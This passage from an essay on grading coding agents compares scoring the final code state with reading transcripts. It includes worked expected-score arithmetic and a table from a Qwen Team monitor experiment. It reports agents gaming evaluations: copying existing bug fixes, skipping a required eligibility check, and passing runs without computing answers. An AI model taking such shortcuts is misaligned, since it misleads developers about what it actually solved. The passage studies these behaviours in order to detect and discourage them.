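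Even a perfect honesty score doesn't reward an agent for looking for failures. An agent that writes "I haven't tried leap days" gets full marks for honesty, and so does one that tested leap days and reported the failure. Confessions show what an agent doesn't know, but the agent needs some other reason to test its code.

### Scoring only the final state

The simplest change is to ignore the transcript and the report and run a fixed test suite on the finished code. If the suite tests 29 February, the untested and failed-test runs fail, and the repaired and passed runs succeed. Both penalties are then zero, but the agent also gets no credit for having checked.

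An agent can still gain by testing, because a test may lead to a repair. Let *d* be the chance that the code is defective before the agent tests it, *k* the share of defects that the agent's test catches, *ρ* the agent's chance of repairing a defect it has found, and *c* the share of defects that the developer's suite catches. If repairs never break working code, testing raises the agent's expected score by

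$$c \, d \, k \, \rho$$

With the earlier invented figures and a complete suite (*c* = 1), the agent whose code works 70% of the time gains 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 0.14. The doubtful agent, whose code works 40% of the time, gains about 0.29. Under the judge that scored by probability, the two agents gained 0.13 and 0.05, even with nearly full credit for repairs. Scoring the final state gives the doubtful agent the stronger reason to test, which is what a developer would want, although an agent that can't repair its code gains nothing by testing it.

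The gain is proportional to *c*. If the suite catches only half of the defects, the gain falls to 0.07 and 0.14, and even a small penalty for extra steps can outweigh it. If the suite has no leap-day test and the code is otherwise sound, all four date-parser runs get full marks, so the agent that found and fixed the bug scores no higher than the one that found it and left it unfixed.

The tests also have to match the request. The Qwen Team found that some automatically collected coding tasks had tests that checked something unrelated to the request, or treated a spelling mistake in the original code as the expected output. They built a judge to find such tasks. On human-labelled examples, it approved 87% of the tasks whose tests matched the request, and 76% of the tasks it approved had matching tests. Training without the tasks the judge rejected gave better results on two of three coding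 benchmarks and similar results on the third.

Ignoring the path also hides how an agent reached a correct result. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, 25 refunds were correct even though the agent had skipped the eligibility check, and a grader that looked only at the refund would pass them all. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found that the agent had apparently never computed its answer in one of 22 passing runs by Claude Opus 5 and ten of 21 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

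Training on the final state can encourage such shortcuts. In the Qwen Team's coding tasks, agents sometimes looked up the existing fix for a bug instead of working it out. The team added a monitor that read the transcripts and lowered the reward for suspicious steps. The table shows the average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
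| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at total passes would choose the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer problems legitimately. The same monitor supplied the training penalty and the counts in the table, so the model trained with it may also have used shortcuts that the monitor missed. Still, the transcript contained information that the test results lacked.

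The transcript also adds evidence in the failed-test run. If the suite has no leap-day test, the agent's own test is the only evidence that the code is broken, and a grader that ignores the transcript gives full marks to code that the agent has seen fail. A developer who collects several attempts at the same task could recover some of this evidence by running every agent's tests on the final code of every attempt. Both the untested parser and the failed-test one would then fail the leap-day test. Somebody would have to check the tests first, since a mistaken one would fail every correct attempt.
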